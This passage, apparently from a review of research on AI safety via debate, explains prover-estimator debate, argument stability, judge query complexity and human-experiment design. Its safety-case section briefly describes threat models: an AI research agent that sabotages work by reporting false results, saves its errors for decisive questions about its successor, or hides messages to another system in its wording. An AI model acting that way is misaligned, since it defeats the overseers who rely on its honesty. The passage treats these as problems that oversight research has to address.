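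A full debate repeats the split several times. In each round, Alice can also earn a reward by showing that Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the probability he gave for the claim they support. The rewards grow each round, so if Bob lies early, he loses more when his estimates finally have to match a person's verdict.

The method needs arguments that survive small errors, a property the researchers call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

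Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two-thirds of them found that it works. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. If exactly one of those steps is always wrong, each step can have only a 0.1% chance of error even though the conclusion is certainly false.

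The main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can secure a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. If she often gives wrong answers, a Bob with limited extra computing power can push her average reward below that minimum, even if her argument is unstable. An honest Alice with a true but unstable argument may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe error, and suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs instead.

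Three things limit what a developer can take from the theorem. It guarantees correct answers only on average over a set of questions, not on each one. The bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 with three subclaims and more than a billion with ten. The proof shows that a good Bob exists by describing a procedure that uses the right answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Training would have to produce a good Bob some other way, and the estimator in Guan and Hou's experiment with small models did not improve.

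An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main proof. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a successor that those three developed with Brown-Cohen. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she also says which of them are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure.

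If Alice says that two-thirds of published papers support her claim when at most half do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support it, and checking one of them at random exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single wrong paper would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

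With five levels of splitting and ρ equal to 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 3,000 debates would have a 95% chance of catching it. If each split had 99 parts, following every branch would mean checking more than nine billion claims. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

The same paper proves that no method can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask people questions one at a time. Debate could do much better only by using some known regularity in how people judge. The researchers doubt that anyone could describe human judgement as exactly as one can describe a computer program, but they leave open whether a weaker regularity would help.

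### How little the judge has to read

Human time is expensive, so a developer also wants to know how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits (zeros and ones) of the question and the debate that the judge reads, and calls the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity.

Suppose answering a question takes a circuit of about a million gates, each performing one simple logical operation on two bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If one is wrong, Bob writes down its location, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge reads the location and three more bits, which are Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit of size s, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

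More generally, the researchers showed that a debate can settle essentially any problem in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't read much less than that, because a question that depends on all of its n bits requires the judge to read at least log₂(n) bits.

The result again assumes the all-powerful debaters of 2018, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also assumes that the judge reads correctly, and misreading one of Bob's 20 bits would lead the judge to the wrong gate. A bit is much smaller than a human judgement. A person deciding whether a study has a serious flaw may need to read several pages first. The theorem therefore shows that the disputed point can be very small, but not that a person could settle it in seconds.

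### What happens when the judge is wrong

All of these methods use two debaters because human judgement has no exact definition. A single untrusted prover can convince a quick checker of any true answer in PSPACE, but the known ways of doing this need an exact definition of the problem and fail when part of the computation is a black box, such as a person's opinion. A second debater solves this by pointing to the place where the checker needs to consult the black box.

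Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this relies on two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even when a small share, ε, of the human answers were wrong. Their most efficient method for this case checks a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, so a conclusion that tolerates half as many errors needs about twice as many checks. They suggest that developers could make conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though asking several people helps only if they don't share the same mistake.

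Their condition is similar to stability, so theorists who disagree about whether a second debater is needed agree that a conclusion should not depend on any single human answer. Many important conclusions do, including most mathematical proofs and any safety argument that a single overlooked flaw would invalidate.

Wrong verdicts also affect what the debaters learn. Most of the proofs concern whether a winning strategy exists for a judge whom the debaters already understand. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how debaters could learn the judge's standards from verdicts alone. They found problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × k if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast,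 k wrong labels need cause only slightly more than k extra mistakes in the long run.

Lechner and colleagues also found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Both results concern problems constructed to be difficult, so they show what can go wrong rather than what usually does. They still count against the assumption that a few bad verdicts do only a little harm.

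### From a theorem to a safe system

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 safety case sketch shows where such theorems would fit into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a real system will not cause serious harm in a particular use. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to be honest and continues the training while the agent is in use.

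The argument rests on the same four claims as the institute's research agenda. The proofs address only the claim that good play brings correct answers, which is also the one that depends on human judgement. A theorem about the rules cannot show that the agent has learned to play well, because training may have explored too few strategies to find the strong ones. The developer relies on continued training to keep the agent honest in use, correcting it if its behaviour starts to change.

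The agent must also work in a setting where being right most of the time is enough, because that is the kind of guarantee prover-estimator debate offers. If a theorem ensured that the agent was right at least 99.5% of the time, up to 50 of 10,000 answers could still be wrong. That may be acceptable if the errors are scattered over routine experiments, but not if the agent can save them for the few answers that decide whether its successor is safe.

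In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues described their theorem as a contribution to such a case and acknowledged that many gaps remain. They were concerned about systematic errors by people, and also that debaters might hide information in the subclaims they write. An agent could win every debate honestly and still pass messages to another system through its choice of wording.

### What only experiments on people can settle

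Mathematics can show that a conclusion follows if people answer certain questions correctly. It can't show that they do. The assumptions behind the proofs therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| Assumption | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The rules favour the honest side if the judge is right | Proof |
| The conclusion survives small errors in the subclaims | Proof, once it is clear how the subclaims combine |
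| The honest debater can find errors or estimate probabilities well | Proof for some well-defined problems, otherwise tests of AI models |
| Training finds the honest strategy | Tests of AI models |
| The debaters can predict people's judgements | Comparing their predictions with people's answers |
| People answer the final, narrow question correctly | Experiments on people |
| People can tell whether the subclaims really support the claim | Experiments on people |

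Most human experiments on debate have asked people to judge a whole debate, whereas the theorems usually need the judge to answer only one small question correctly at the end. Accuracy of 88% on whole debates doesn't show how often people would get the small questions right, and they might do much better. An experiment could test this by collecting the final questions from debates on problems with known answers and showing each to people who have not read the rest of the debate.

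Such a test would need many judgements, because the theorems allow for little error by judges. If people answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate on questions of that kind was below 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. They would also have to draw the questions from debates in which a trained debater was trying to find people's weak points.

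The final assumption in the table has received less attention. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that people can easily verify whether a set of subclaims is enough to settle the original claim. This can be hard even when every subclaim is true. For example, a debater might argue that a drug is safe because no trial found damage to the heart or liver, and leave out the kidneys. Researchers could test this assumption by giving people complete and incomplete breakdowns of the same claim and counting how often they notice the gap, with and without an opponent to point it out.
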